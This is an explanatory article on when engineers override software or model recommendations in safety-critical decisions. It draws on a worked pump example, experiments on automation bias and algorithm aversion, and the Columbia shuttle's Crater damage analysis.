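# Human disagreement with automated recommendations in safety-critical engineering decisions

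## What it means to disagree with an automated recommendation

A person disagrees with an automated recommendation when software or a model recommends one course of action and the person, who is responsible for the decision, prefers another. In safety-critical engineering, where a wrong decision can kill people or destroy costly equipment, such disagreements arise over pumps, bridges, power grids, oil wells and spacecraft. The person may have noticed something the model leaves out or may be wrong, and it is often hard to tell which at the time of the decision. Psychologists, statisticians and engineers have each studied part of the problem, mostly using different terms, so it helps to define some first.

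In a hypothetical chemical plant, a pump circulates cooling water. Monitoring software tracks the pump's vibration, bearing temperature and motor current. It estimates a 1% chance that a bearing will fail before the planned shutdown in six weeks, and recommends leaving the pump in service. The engineer responsible for the pump has just walked past it, does not like the sound, and wants it taken out of service today.

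### The terms, applied to the pump

A recommendation is an output of software or a model that favours a particular engineering action. It does not have to be worded as advice. If software printed only a figure of 1% for a pump, and a plant rule kept pumps in service whenever their figure was below 10%, the figure would still be a recommendation, because under the rule it means keeping the pump in service.

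An override is a decision by a responsible person to do something other than what the model recommends, or to change the model's inputs or outputs before acting. If the software recommends leaving a pump running, an engineer can override it by removing the pump anyway or by entering a harsher load until the software recommends removal. The second method is much harder to spot afterwards. An engineer who complains but leaves the pump running has disagreed with the recommendation without overriding it.

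For some systems, the power to override is becoming a legal requirement. The human-oversight rule in the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them "disregard, override or reverse" an output (European Commission, *Article 14*). The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). They probably would not cover the pump software. In an example based on draft guidelines, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance places a predictive-maintenance tool for gas pipelines outside the high-risk class, because the tool does not control safety functions directly and the existing safety systems work without it.

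Suppose the software's supplier checked its predictions by running bearings to failure on a test rig, in water between 5 and 40 °C. Those conditions are the model's validated range, where someone has checked its predictions against tests or field data. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) uses the term "domain of validation" for the region of model inputs where the model's responses agree well with such data. The standard also notes that people can run a model beyond that region, and the pump software can still print a figure for water at 70 °C. In the handbook that accompanies the standard, NASA (2026) calls the edge of safe use the "limits of operation". Beyond those limits, accuracy, precision and uncertainty are all "indeterminate", so nobody knows how large the error is or whether the prediction is too high or too low.

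Suppose the bearings on the test rig nearly always outlasted the prediction. Within its validated range, the software is then a conservative model, meaning that it errs towards predicting more harm or less capacity than is real. (Engineers also add caution on purpose, by multiplying a load or dividing a strength by a factor of safety.) Plant staff who have watched a conservative model for years may start to treat its predictions as worst cases. The tests don't justify doing this at 70 °C, because they used cooler water.

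A missing factor affects the outcome but is not represented in the model. For example, the grout under the pump's baseplate may have cracked, making the whole machine flex as it runs, but the software has no input for grout. Every model leaves things out. NASA treats this as part of "abstraction" and points out that each abstraction rests on the assumption that the simplification does not significantly affect the model's intended uses. Cracked grout is a case where that assumption fails. A check of the validated range can miss it, because NASA defines that range over the model's inputs, and every input may be within range even though the grout has cracked.

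The engineer, though, has not mentioned grout, only that the pump sounds wrong. This may be tacit knowledge, which a practitioner uses reliably but has not written down and may find hard to state. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) had earlier given the example of a cyclist who balances perfectly well with no idea, or an entirely wrong one, of how. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks but cannot use them until they have practised at the bedside. On Polanyi's account, the practitioner relies on many small clues while attending to the disease or the failing bearing, and so knows the clues only through what they indicate together.

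Polanyi's paper describes how tacit knowledge can become partly explicit. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, though never all of them, nor the knack of combining them. In the same way, the engineer might compare a recording of this pump with one of a healthy pump and find a low rumble that the software's filter removes. Polanyi also describes an experiment in which an electric shock followed certain nonsense syllables. The subjects began to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked. Their performance showed that they knew something, even though their explanations were false. By that standard, an engineer's inability to explain a worry is no evidence against it. A record of the engineer's past calls would be better evidence for the worry than the engineer's confidence, which is weak evidence.

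### Four sources of disagreement

Why might the engineer and the software differ about this pump? There are four broad possibilities, and they call for different responses.

The engineer may know something the model lacks, either a factor it leaves out, such as the grout, or more recent information about a factor it includes. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the standard example, from the psychologist Paul Meehl. An actuarial table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on any Friday, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who has seen the leg should ignore the table. Meehl accepted that experts might be good at noticing such exceptions, but he insisted that someone record how often their predictions came true. At the plant, an engineer who disagreed on these grounds could point to the baseplate, or at least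 to a sound, and a colleague could go and check.

An engineer may object to a recommendation on the grounds that the plant is using the model outside its validated range. For example, operators may have raised the water temperature to 70 °C last month. The engineer can make this objection without special knowledge of the pump or a better estimate. Comparing the current inputs with the supplier's test conditions shows whether the objection holds, but not whether the pump is safe, because a prediction from outside the range may still be correct.

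The engineer and the software may also have different aims or weigh errors differently. For example, both might put the chance of failure at 4%. The supplier set the software to recommend removal only above 10%, which suits customers who want to avoid needless stoppages, while the engineer, who would have to answer for a scalded operator, would act at 2%. Inspecting the bearing won't resolve this disagreement because their estimates already match. Asking the engineer for a probability before asking for a decision would reveal the difference.

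Finally, the engineer may be mistaken or inconsistent. Perhaps a similar pump failed last month and every pump has sounded bad since, or the engineer would have passed the same noise on a quieter day. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025), a theoretical paper on algorithms that offer people a short list to choose from, distinguishes this from a difference in aims. A "misaligned" person really wants something else, while a "noisy" person's choices scatter around what that person wants. Playing the engineer the same unlabelled recording twice, a week apart, would expose noise but not a steady false belief, which can be corrected only by seeing whether the pumps fail.

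Engineers who dislike this last explanation face considerable evidence from other fields. Meehl asked in 1954 whether experts or statistical rules predict better from the same data. Recht reports a later meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, covering 136 predictions, in which mechanical rules did clearly better in 46%, the two were about level in 48%, and experts did clearly better in fewer than 6%. Recht argues that this result follows almost by definition from how the comparison is set up. Both sides get the same data, the list of possible outcomes is short, and the score is an average over many cases. The best possible prediction for any case then depends only on how often each outcome occurred among cases with the same data, which statistical rules are designed to work out.

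So an engineer who has only the software's own sensor readings should expect to score worse than a well-fitted model over a series of pumps. This doesn't apply to an engineer who has seen the cracked grout, because the data differ. The result also doesn't decide between the engineer's 2% and the supplier's 10%, because Recht's argument works for any score the judges choose in advance, including one that counts costs, and people with different aims would choose different scores. A single override can have several sources at once. For example, someone with a grudge against the software may hear a real noise in a pump that is running too hot.

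### Four outcomes and what they cost

Whatever the source of the disagreement, the engineer either follows the recommendation or overrides it, and the pump either would or would not have failed before the shutdown.

| Recommendation: leave the pump in service | The pump would have failed | The pump would have lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer follows it | Wrongly followed: a missed hazard | Rightly followed |
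| Engineer overrides it and removes the pump | Rightly overridden | Wrongly overridden: a needless precaution |

*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied on algorithms too much when their own insight was more valuable and too little when it was less valuable.

The two mistakes rarely cost the same. Say that swapping the pump today costs $20,000 in labour and lost production, and that a failure in service, with a release of hot liquid and a damaged reactor, costs $1,000,000. Write *p* for the chance of failure before the shutdown. Leaving the pump in place has an expected cost of *p* × $1,000,000, and removing it costs $20,000 whatever happens. Removal is cheaper on average whenever

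*p* > 20,000 / 1,000,000 = 2%.

At the software's figure of 1%, leaving the pump alone costs $10,000 on average, against $20,000 for removing it, so the recommendation is correct. But if pumps that are about to fail make the noise five times as often as other pumps, hearing it raises the odds of failure from 1:99 to 5:99, and *p* becomes about 4.8%. Leaving the pump alone then costs $48,000 on average, so the override makes sense, even though the pump would have lasted about 95 times in 100.

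This means that a sensible override towards caution will usually fall in the table's "wrongly overridden" box. "Rightly" and "wrongly" refer to the pump's actual condition, so a good decision can still be labelled wrong. With these costs, an engineer could pull 49 healthy pumps for every failing one and still break even.

The same arithmetic can make a bad override look justified. If healthy pumps make the noise just as often as failing ones, *p* stays at 1% and removing the pump loses $10,000 on average, even if the accident would have been dreadful. Precautions also carry risks. Suppose the standby pump has a chance *q* of failing over the same six weeks, and its failure would cost the same. The engineer should then remove the first pump only if *p* exceeds 2% plus *q*. The override is still worthwhile if *q* is 1%, but not if *q* is 3%.

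Overrides in the other direction need much stronger justification. To keep a pump running when the software recommends removing it, the engineer needs grounds for putting the chance of failure below 2%, so being 95% sure that the pump will last is not enough.

### Leaning too far either way

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking other evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting errors into omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. An engineer who never listens to a pump because the screen is green risks an error of omission. One who shuts down a healthy pump on a false alarm, despite a good gauge in plain view, commits an error of commission. Such errors are common in the laboratory, and Skitka's report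 to NASA, *Automation*, found that students followed about four of six false prompts even though they knew their gauges were always accurate. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to avoid an algorithm even when it does better than the alternative, especially after seeing it err. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models people who respond less to predictions as they see more errors. This may be quite reasonable when a system raises constant false alarms, but it becomes aversion if the engineer's own guesses are worse than the system's.

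### What the chosen action hides

Good overrides are hard to tell from biased ones partly because many decisions don't show what would have happened under the rejected action, a problem called selective outcomes. Suppose an engineer removes a pump that an automated system recommended running until a shutdown six weeks away. Nobody will find out whether the pump would have lasted. Mechanics can open the bearing, and a deep crack would support the engineer's decision, but cracked bearings sometimes run for months. If the engineer had left the pump in service, everyone would have known by the shutdown whether it could last.

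Overriding a recommendation distorts the software's record as well as the engineer's. Suppose the software recommends leaving 100 pumps in service, engineers pull the ten that worry them, and the other 90 all last until the shutdown. The software now has 90 successes and no visible failures. The maintenance log would be the same whether or not the ten pumps would have failed. If they would have, the engineers prevented ten accidents and made the software look better than it is. If they would have lasted too, the plant spent $200,000 unnecessarily.

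When the software recommends removing the pump and the engineer keeps it running, the result of the override becomes known. A plant that judges its engineers only on overrides with known results will therefore review mostly those in which they took the greater risk and miss nearly all of the cautious ones.

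## Experiments on when people reject automated advice

Researchers running an experiment usually know the right answer in every case, so they can score each rejection of advice as well as each acceptance. In a plant, once an engineer removes a pump, nobody learns whether it would have lasted. Experiments are less realistic, though, because many of the participants are students or people recruited online, and their mistakes harm nobody.

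Much of this research uses a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A participant makes an estimate, sees advice and then makes a final estimate. Someone who first predicts a temperature of 20 °C, sees advice of 30 °C and settles on 24 °C has moved 40% of the way towards the advice, which gives a "weight of advice" of 0.4. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it outright.

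### Engineers and an algorithm that errs

Chacon, Reyes and Kausel (2025), in *Are engineers more likely to avoid algorithms after they see them err?*, used this design to compare engineers with other people. The 427 participants in their two studies predicted either currency exchange rates or maximum temperatures over nine days, outside the laboratory, with advice from an algorithm or a human. Engineers relied less on the inaccurate algorithm over time. This trend depended on both the source of the advice and whether the participant was an engineer, so a general weariness of advice cannot fully explain it.

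The nine days matter because most earlier studies had measured people's use of algorithms only once. Reyes, Kausel and Chacón (2022) began to fill that gap in *A Longitudinal Approach for Understanding Algorithm Use*, which followed 401 people who made financial predictions for 18 days. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, even if they have seen the algorithm outperform the human.

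A fall in use doesn't show that engineers are especially prone to algorithm aversion unless their own guesses were worse than the algorithm's. Engineers may have noticed the errors sooner. The tasks, which included predicting exchange rates, also gave them no chance to use their professional knowledge.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst ran a series of experiments in which air traffic controllers did a task much closer to their normal work. They had to resolve conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. In the largest trial, described in the aerospace magazine Leonardo Times, sixteen Irish controllers first solved a set of conflicts in a simulator without help. They later faced the same conflicts with software that suggested a solution, which they could accept or reject.

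In half the cases, the "automated" solution was a replay of what that controller had done before. In the other half, it was a colleague's different but workable solution. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues' and responded to them faster. They still rejected 61 of the 256 replays (23.8%), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a summary of the follow-up project.

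One explanation is that controllers are inconsistent. Modest inconsistency would be enough. Suppose each conflict has two workable solutions, and a controller picks the favourite with probability *s* each time. If the controller rejects any suggestion that differs from today's choice, the chance of accepting a replay is the chance of making the same choice twice:

*s*² + (1 − *s*)² = 0.762, which gives *s* ≈ 0.86.

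So a strict controller who chose the favourite 86% of the time would reject about as many replays as the real controllers did. But a perfectly consistent controller who distrusted software and rejected a quarter of its suggestions would produce the same figure, so we can't tell the two apart from the count of 61.

In 2015, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tried to separate these explanations in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, using 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Each controller solved one right-angle conflict four times, with other scenarios in between to stop them recognising it. Only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. However, 11 of the 14, including all the experienced controllers, were consistent in whether the aircraft they steered passed behind or in front of the other one. The remaining three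 chose each option twice. The amount of inconsistency therefore depends on what counts as the same solution, and a controller might reject a replay because it reproduced the wrong feature of an earlier decision.

Two weeks after those runs, the controllers received advice. Five experienced controllers saw 20 suggestions, some labelled as coming from automation and some from a human controller. They rejected only one, which was too few to compare rejections between the labels, but they rated solutions labelled as human slightly safer than identical ones labelled as automated. Some admitted accepting suggestions they disagreed with. The trainees rejected 4 of 18 suggestions in their own style and 6 of 18 in a colleague's style, a difference far too small to be statistically significant.

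The 23.8% is a share of all recommendations, so inconsistency could account for a much larger share of disagreements. Suppose a group of engineers would reject 24 of every 100 recommendations even if each one repeated their own past decision. If they override 30 of every 100, up to 24 of those 30 overrides, or 80%, might be due to inconsistency and give no information about the model. If they override 60, the share falls to at most 40%.

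These are rough upper limits. Some controllers may have rejected a replay because they disliked automation or because a second look gave them a better idea. They also had little to lose by rejecting a suggestion. In the Swedish study, the researchers told participants that every suggestion would resolve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, and encouraged them to find something more suitable. An engineer who has to spend $20,000 to act on a passing preference will probably do so less often than these controllers did.

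### Passive and active users

A controller has a solution to compare with the software's, but a user whose only job is to feed data into a program may not. Woods criticised this arrangement in *Cognitive Technologies* in 1985, when companies were building "expert systems", programs meant to solve problems as a specialist would. In the design he described, the program requests data, the user supplies it, and the program gives a diagnosis, which the user accepts or overrides. The user is supposed to reject bad diagnoses while taking little part in reaching them.

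Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used an expert system to diagnose faults in an electromechanical device. Technicians who passively gathered the data it requested and followed its instructions did worse than those who formed their own view of the fault and steered the session. Some instructions were incomplete and some situations were outside the system's competence, so someone had to notice when the diagnosis was going wrong. But the technicians took on these roles without being assigned them, and the active ones may have been more skilled to begin with.

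Woods had also warned of a "double-bind" for users who are responsible for the result but can only accept or reject a finished answer. Some will find grounds to reject everything, while others will stop exercising judgement because the consequences of wrongly overriding the machine are too serious. He quoted an example from circuit design, in which a program lays out a chip but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer who has to finish it doesn't know why the program put anything where it did, and must rethink the whole layout.

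Software can support a more active role for the person making the decision. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, asked 32 professional pilots to decide where to divert a flight. One version of their software recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. Another gave only hints throughout the flight, marking possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway. A third combined the two, and a fourth had no AI. Pilots who had the hints thought more about matters beyond the system's limits. They also decided faster when the software combined hints with recommendations.

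### Good and bad predictions

Woods returned to the subject decades later with Dane Morey and Mike Rayo, in an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely. Each participant worked through 10 cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant rating concern high for patients heading for an emergency and low for the rest.

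Everyone saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other details. The researchers compared four conditions: no AI help, a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, AI annotations of the relevant data, or both. Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the predictions were most wrong, performance worsened by more than 100%. The score measures how well people's concern matched the patients' condition, so this doesn't mean that every decision was wrong. The annotations made little difference, even where they didn't support the prediction. Rayo said that the indicator, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

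Skitka's experiment for NASA, in which students followed most of the false prompts, also found both gains and losses from automation. Half of the 80 students had an automated aid and half worked without one. Over 100 events, the aided group responded correctly to about 89 on average, compared with 84 for the unaided group. But on the six events where the aid gave no prompt, the aided group missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for the unaided group, who had been watching the gauges throughout. The aided students also thought that the aid caught only 81% of events, when it caught 94%. They relied on the aid too much even though they underrated it, so an engineer's stated scepticism about a model may be a poor guide to whether the engineer checks it.

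The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to engineers. The nursing participants were mostly undergraduates, and all the evidence they could use was on the screen. An engineer who doubts a prediction about a pump may have days to take another measurement or ask a colleague. Controllers and pilots are trained for safety-critical work, but they often have to decide within seconds or minutes. Chacon and colleagues studied engineers, but on tasks outside engineering. Experiments with AI-written hazard analyses come closer to what engineers do.

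The method of the Ohio State experiment carries over better. A plant that tested its engineers only with accurate predictions would learn nothing about how they respond when they need to object. It would also be unwise to assume engineers will notice contrary readings just because the readings are on the same screen as a prominent recommendation.

### Averaging with a constant weight

Why would people follow a model too closely in some cases and too loosely in others? Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong propose a simple answer in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. People take a weighted average of their own prediction and the model's, and use roughly the same weight every time:

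final estimate = *w* × model's prediction + (1 − *w*) × own prediction.

*w* does not measure whether the person has valuable information that the model lacks. Suppose a model predicts another 20 weeks of bearing life for each of two pumps, and an engineer puts 60% of the weight on the model in both cases. For the first pump, the engineer has only the model's sensor readings and misjudges them. For the second, the engineer has found cracked grout and correctly judges that it will halve the life of the bearing.

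| | Pump with no private information | Pump with cracked grout |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 20 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Engineer's own prediction | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Weighted average (*w* = 0.6) | 16.8 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Best estimate | 20 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Error of the average | 3.2 weeks too short | 6 weeks too long |

The engineer ends up with almost the same estimate for both pumps, although one will last twice as long as the other. The engineer departs from the model for no good reason in the first case and doesn't depart nearly far enough in the second. Choosing a different constant weight reduces one error and increases the other. With *w* = 0.9, the first error shrinks to 0.8 weeks and the second grows to 9 weeks. With *w* = 0.2, they are 6.4 and 2 weeks.

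A weight of 0.6 is realistic. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 69 people each made 32 forecasts. In rounds with a single adviser, the fitted weight on the advice was 0.65 for an "enterprise" AI and 0.55 for both a personal AI and a human expert. Averages like these don't show that each person used the same weight throughout, so Balakrishnan and colleagues needed their own experiment.

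Participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. The researchers confirmed the bias towards constant weights and found that it raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, they showed people which features the algorithm used, but not how it worked, and error fell by 25%. In a third, they encouraged people to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of private information, rather than average its predictions with their own, and error fell by 34%.

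The table shows why the third approach helps. An engineer asked for a complete prediction reworks the sensor readings and adds a fresh error to them. An engineer asked only how much to adjust for facts that the model lacks should answer "nothing" for the first pump and "minus 10 weeks" for the second, which makes both estimates correct. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* supports this with a mathematical model and with experiments on students and online workers. Asking for the adjustment gave more accurate predictions than asking for a full forecast. The advantage grows with the random error people make in handling the data they share with the algorithm, and it disappears for a perfectly consistent forecaster. It also shrinks as people become more erratic in judging their private information, so an engineer who can't estimate the grout's effect to within 15 weeks will gain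 less from being asked only for an adjustment.

### Why people discount alarms

People who ignore alarms can look careless, but rare faults make most alarms false even when the detector is good. Take a monitor that detects 95% of real faults and raises a false alarm in 5% of healthy cases, and suppose that one case in 1,000 has a real fault. In 100,000 cases:

- 100 have a fault, and the monitor raises an alarm in 95 of them.
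- 99,900 are healthy, and the monitor raises an alarm in 4,995 of them.

The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore 95 / (95 + 4,995), or about 1.9%. An operator would investigate about 54 alarms for each real fault. Someone who assumed every alarm was false would be right about 98 times in 100, but would miss every fault the monitor detected.

Whether an operator is wrong to discount an alarm depends on the response being considered. At the costs given earlier, $20,000 to remove the pump and $1,000,000 for a failure, removal is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above 2%. Removing the pump after every alarm would cost about $1.07 million for each real fault found, slightly more than a failure. Sending someone to look at the pump for $500 would cost about $27,000 per fault, assuming that the person could recognise it. So the operator has good reason to have the pump inspected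 after an alarm, rather than remove it on the alarm alone or ignore the alarm.

The alarm raised the chance of a fault 19-fold, from 0.1% to 1.9%. If the engineer also hears a noise that failing pumps make five times as often as healthy ones, and the noise is independent of the alarm, the chance rises to about 8.7%, and removal is easily worth the money. Woods argued that people should treat automated output this way, as evidence to weigh rather than an answer to accept or reject. He also noted that this evidence quickly loses value if the detector is biased towards one answer, however sensitive it is. In the example, cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.5% of healthy cases would make about 16% of alarms real, even with no improvement in detection.

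People may also stop responding to advice just because it is constant. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants responded more to advice that appeared only at selected times. These times were chosen to favour cases where the algorithm was more accurate than the person's first prediction. The researchers suspected that people get used to frequent advice and value scarce advice more. But the scarce advice was also more useful, which could also explain the stronger response.

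### Explanations, workload and accountability

Explanations can make people either more or less likely to accept a recommendation. Zhang and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that explanations often lead people, including experts, to trust a recommendation blindly. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes research in which people who could see how an algorithm worked were more inclined to question it. In the Swedish controller study, trainees said that a richer display made the reasons for a suggestion easier to understand, but they accepted no more suggestions with it than without it.

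Part of the conflict comes from counting acceptances, since accepting more advice is an improvement only if the advice is good. What people learn from the explanation also matters. A list of the model's inputs lets an engineer see that grout isn't among them, which may be why the list of features reduced error in the demand experiment. A justification of the output is less useful for finding what is missing. According to Zhang and colleagues, displaying the model's confidence has repeatedly helped people rely on it more appropriately. But this works only if the confidence is well calibrated, and a model can be wrong when its confidence is high.

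Sometimes people reject an alert because their display seems to contradict it. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* describes a simulator study in which pilots had to avoid collisions while approaching closely spaced parallel runways. They agreed with automatic alerts significantly more when the display was consistent with the alerting system. Disagreement could therefore come from a mismatch between the display and the alerting system, without any special insight on the pilot's part.

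People tend to override automated advice less under time pressure. *Discretion in the Loop* cites work by Snyder and colleagues in which people relied on algorithms more when they had to decide quickly. One countermeasure is making people commit to a decision before they see the recommendation, or making them wait for it to appear. Zhang and colleagues report that such measures work but that users dislike them. The measures also leave users without support while they think. An aid doesn't necessarily make people feel less busy, either. The students in Skitka's study found the task just as difficult with the aid as without it, and performed no better on the tracking task that took most of their attention.

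Accountability has a less predictable effect. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) paid 220 people to identify blurred images over 50 rounds. After each first answer, participants saw a recommendation from an AI that they knew to be 85% accurate, and could switch to it. All of them expected a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won a bonus for accuracy. Half also knew that the caller would review how often they had followed the AI. Knowing this reduced their use of recommendations by 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 44% of rounds, and their final accuracy from 80.9% to 78.2%. Almog roughly calculates that the answers people kept because of the review were right only about a quarter of the time.

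Participants in this experiment lost no money by appearing to depend on the AI, and the caller was a stranger. An engineer whose manager tracks "independent judgement" might feel more pressure to override the AI, although the effect in this experiment was concentrated among participants from ethnic minorities, and white participants showed no response. A review of outcomes could instead discourage overrides. Almog cites evidence that algorithmic recommendations may shield judges from blame when they make visible mistakes, and an engineer who expects blame for a failed override has a similar reason to follow the model.

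## Columbia, 2003: engineers discount a damage prediction

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, while Columbia was in orbit, and used a computer program to estimate the damage. The program predicted a hole deeper than the heat-resistant tiles on the underside of the wing. The engineers decided that the real hole would be shallower and that Columbia could land safely.

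The engineers had overridden the program by changing its output, in the riskier direction, before anyone acted on it. But the program's prediction was about the tiles, and the foam made the fatal hole in another part of the wing, which the engineers had assessed separately. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage* therefore gave too simple an account when it reported, soon after the accident, investigators' concern that the engineers had missed the danger by arbitrarily dismissing the program's results.

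### What Crater computes

The program was called Crater. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), its equation dates from 1966, when engineers on the Apollo programme needed to estimate damage from micrometeoroids, tiny particles in space. Engineers later adapted it to predict how deeply foam, ice or launch-site debris would penetrate a shuttle tile:

*p* = 0.0195 × (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × *d* × *ρ*ₚ^0.27 × (*V* − *V*∗)^(2/3) / (*S*ₜ^(1/4) × *ρ*ₜ^(1/6))

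- *p* is the depth of the hole.
- *L*, *d* and *ρ*ₚ are the length, diameter and density of the projectile.
- *V* is the part of the projectile's speed directed straight into the tile, and *V*∗ is the speed needed to break the tile's hard coating.
- *S*ₜ and *ρ*ₜ are the compressive strength and density of the tile.

The 0.0195 is an empirical constant, so the equation's accuracy depends on the tests behind it. Those tests used projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, fired at or dropped on single tiles. The board estimated that the foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times the size of the largest test projectile. During the mission, the engineers thought it might be 640 times the size. Nobody had tested bigger pieces because nobody believed that such debris could hit the shuttle.

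The foam's density, speed and length-to-diameter ratio were all within the equation's stated limits. Its diameter was the only input outside them, at 6 inches when the maximum was 2.

The effect of size is easy to calculate if speed and materials stay fixed, because only the terms in *L* and *d* change. One test projectile was a cylinder 3/8 inch across and 3 inches long. For the Columbia analysis, the engineers used a cylinder 6 inches across and 20 inches long.

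Small cylinder: (3 / 0.375)^0.45 × 0.375 ≈ 0.96

Large cylinder: (20 / 6)^0.45 × 6 ≈ 10.3

The equation therefore predicts a hole about 11 times as deep for the large cylinder, which has about 1,700 times the volume. Under the equation, doubling every dimension of a projectile doubles the depth of the hole. No test had checked this relationship at anything like this size, though it may be a reasonable guess.

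The coating term, *V*∗, made the extrapolation worse. In the tests, this threshold fell as projectiles got bigger, from 542 feet per second for the smallest to 208 for a 3-cubic-inch piece. *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003), the slides that Boeing's engineers prepared during the mission, used 33 for the foam, a value that nobody had measured. Foam that hits at 720 feet per second and an angle of 10 degrees moves into the tile at only about 125 feet per second. That is below 208, so with that threshold Crater would have predicted no hole. With 33, it predicted a hole 3.4 inches deep, enough to go through the tile.

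### Two reasons to expect a shallower hole

The slides listed several places where the foam might have struck. These are the results for the lightest type of tile, in inches:

| Location | Angle of impact | Tile thickness | Predicted depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13° | 2.6–2.8 | 4.7 |
| B | 6° | 2.3–2.4 | 2.8 |
| C | 8° | 2.0–2.4 | 3.3 |
| D | 8° | 1.9–2.0 | 3.4 |
| F | 6° | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The damage predicted in every row would expose the shuttle's aluminium skin to the heat of re-entry. The engineers gave two reasons for not taking the figures literally.

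One reason the engineers discounted the prediction was that Crater had overpredicted damage in the past. Crater was conservative within its validated range, and it even predicted damage for test conditions that had caused none. But the tests showed this only for small projectiles. Crater's equation gives an 11-fold increase in depth from the small cylinder to the large one. If the true increase were more than 22-fold, Crater would underpredict the depth for the large cylinder even if it predicted twice the true depth for the small one. The engineers knew about this gap. On the slide where they argued that Crater was conservative, they also noted that the flight was "significantly outside of test database" and that foam could do significant damage once it got through the coating.

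They also had one comparison with a piece of foam of roughly the same size, which came off during a 1992 Columbia flight and left a gouge half an inch deep. When Parker and colleagues put their estimate of that impact into Crater, it predicted 0.53 inches, so there was hardly any overprediction to rely on. This is weak evidence either way, because the team had to estimate the speed and angle and may have picked values that fitted. Adding 2 degrees to the angle would have tripled the predicted depth.

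The other reason was that Crater treats each tile as uniform, although the bottom layer is denser and much stronger than the rest. An engineer who knows this should expect a shallower hole than Crater predicts. The slides contain a rough check of how much shallower. At location A, replacing the light tile with one more than twice as dense throughout cuts the predicted depth from 4.7 inches to 3.2, which is still deeper than the tile. The bottom layer may be stronger than that dense tile, but showing that it would stop the foam needed a test or a calculation. The slides included neither, only the statement that the layer would remain "even for worst case". The engineers who calculated the heating then assumed that the bottom layer had survived, so their finding of no burn-through relied on this judgement and could not confirm it.

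Crater also left out factors that could have made the damage worse. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford who had studied the tiles in 1990, told the Los Angeles Times that the analysis should have considered tiles that were badly glued on. She also thought the engineers had been "going a bit fast" in calling Crater conservative based on so few samples. James Hallock, a member of the investigation board, asked why they hadn't considered ice in the foam, which would have made it heavier. Adjusting a prediction for an omitted factor that would reduce the damage, but not for those that would increase it, makes the result too optimistic, even if the adjustment is sound.

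The engineers may still have been right about the tiles. In the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003), James Walker of the Southwest Research Institute found that whether foam damages a tile depends on the foam's speed perpendicular to the surface. In his simulations, a one-inch foam cube did no damage at a perpendicular speed of about 181 feet per second and left a crater at about 274. The speeds and angles in Boeing's table give perpendicular speeds between 73 and 162 feet per second. If the threshold is the same for a large block, the tiles might have had little damage, although the gouge from 1992 suggests that large pieces can do some harm at shallow angles. The accident didn't settle the question because the foam didn't hit the tiles.

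### The leading edge

The front edge of the shuttle's wing was made of reinforced carbon-carbon panels instead of tiles. This hard composite could withstand higher temperatures. To assess the panels, the engineers used a separate algorithm, similar to Crater, that had been calibrated in 1984 by firing cylinders of ice 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long. They had no test data for foam hitting the panels.

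For debris moving at 720 feet per second, the algorithm predicted a penetration depth of 0.18 inches at an impact angle of 10 degrees, 0.23 at 15 degrees and 0.28 at 20 degrees. The panels were nominally 0.233 inches thick, so the algorithm predicted that debris striking at more than about 15 degrees would go through. A separate team had worked out 15 possible strikes. Only one hit the leading edge, at 21 degrees, where the predicted depth was about a quarter more than the panel's thickness.

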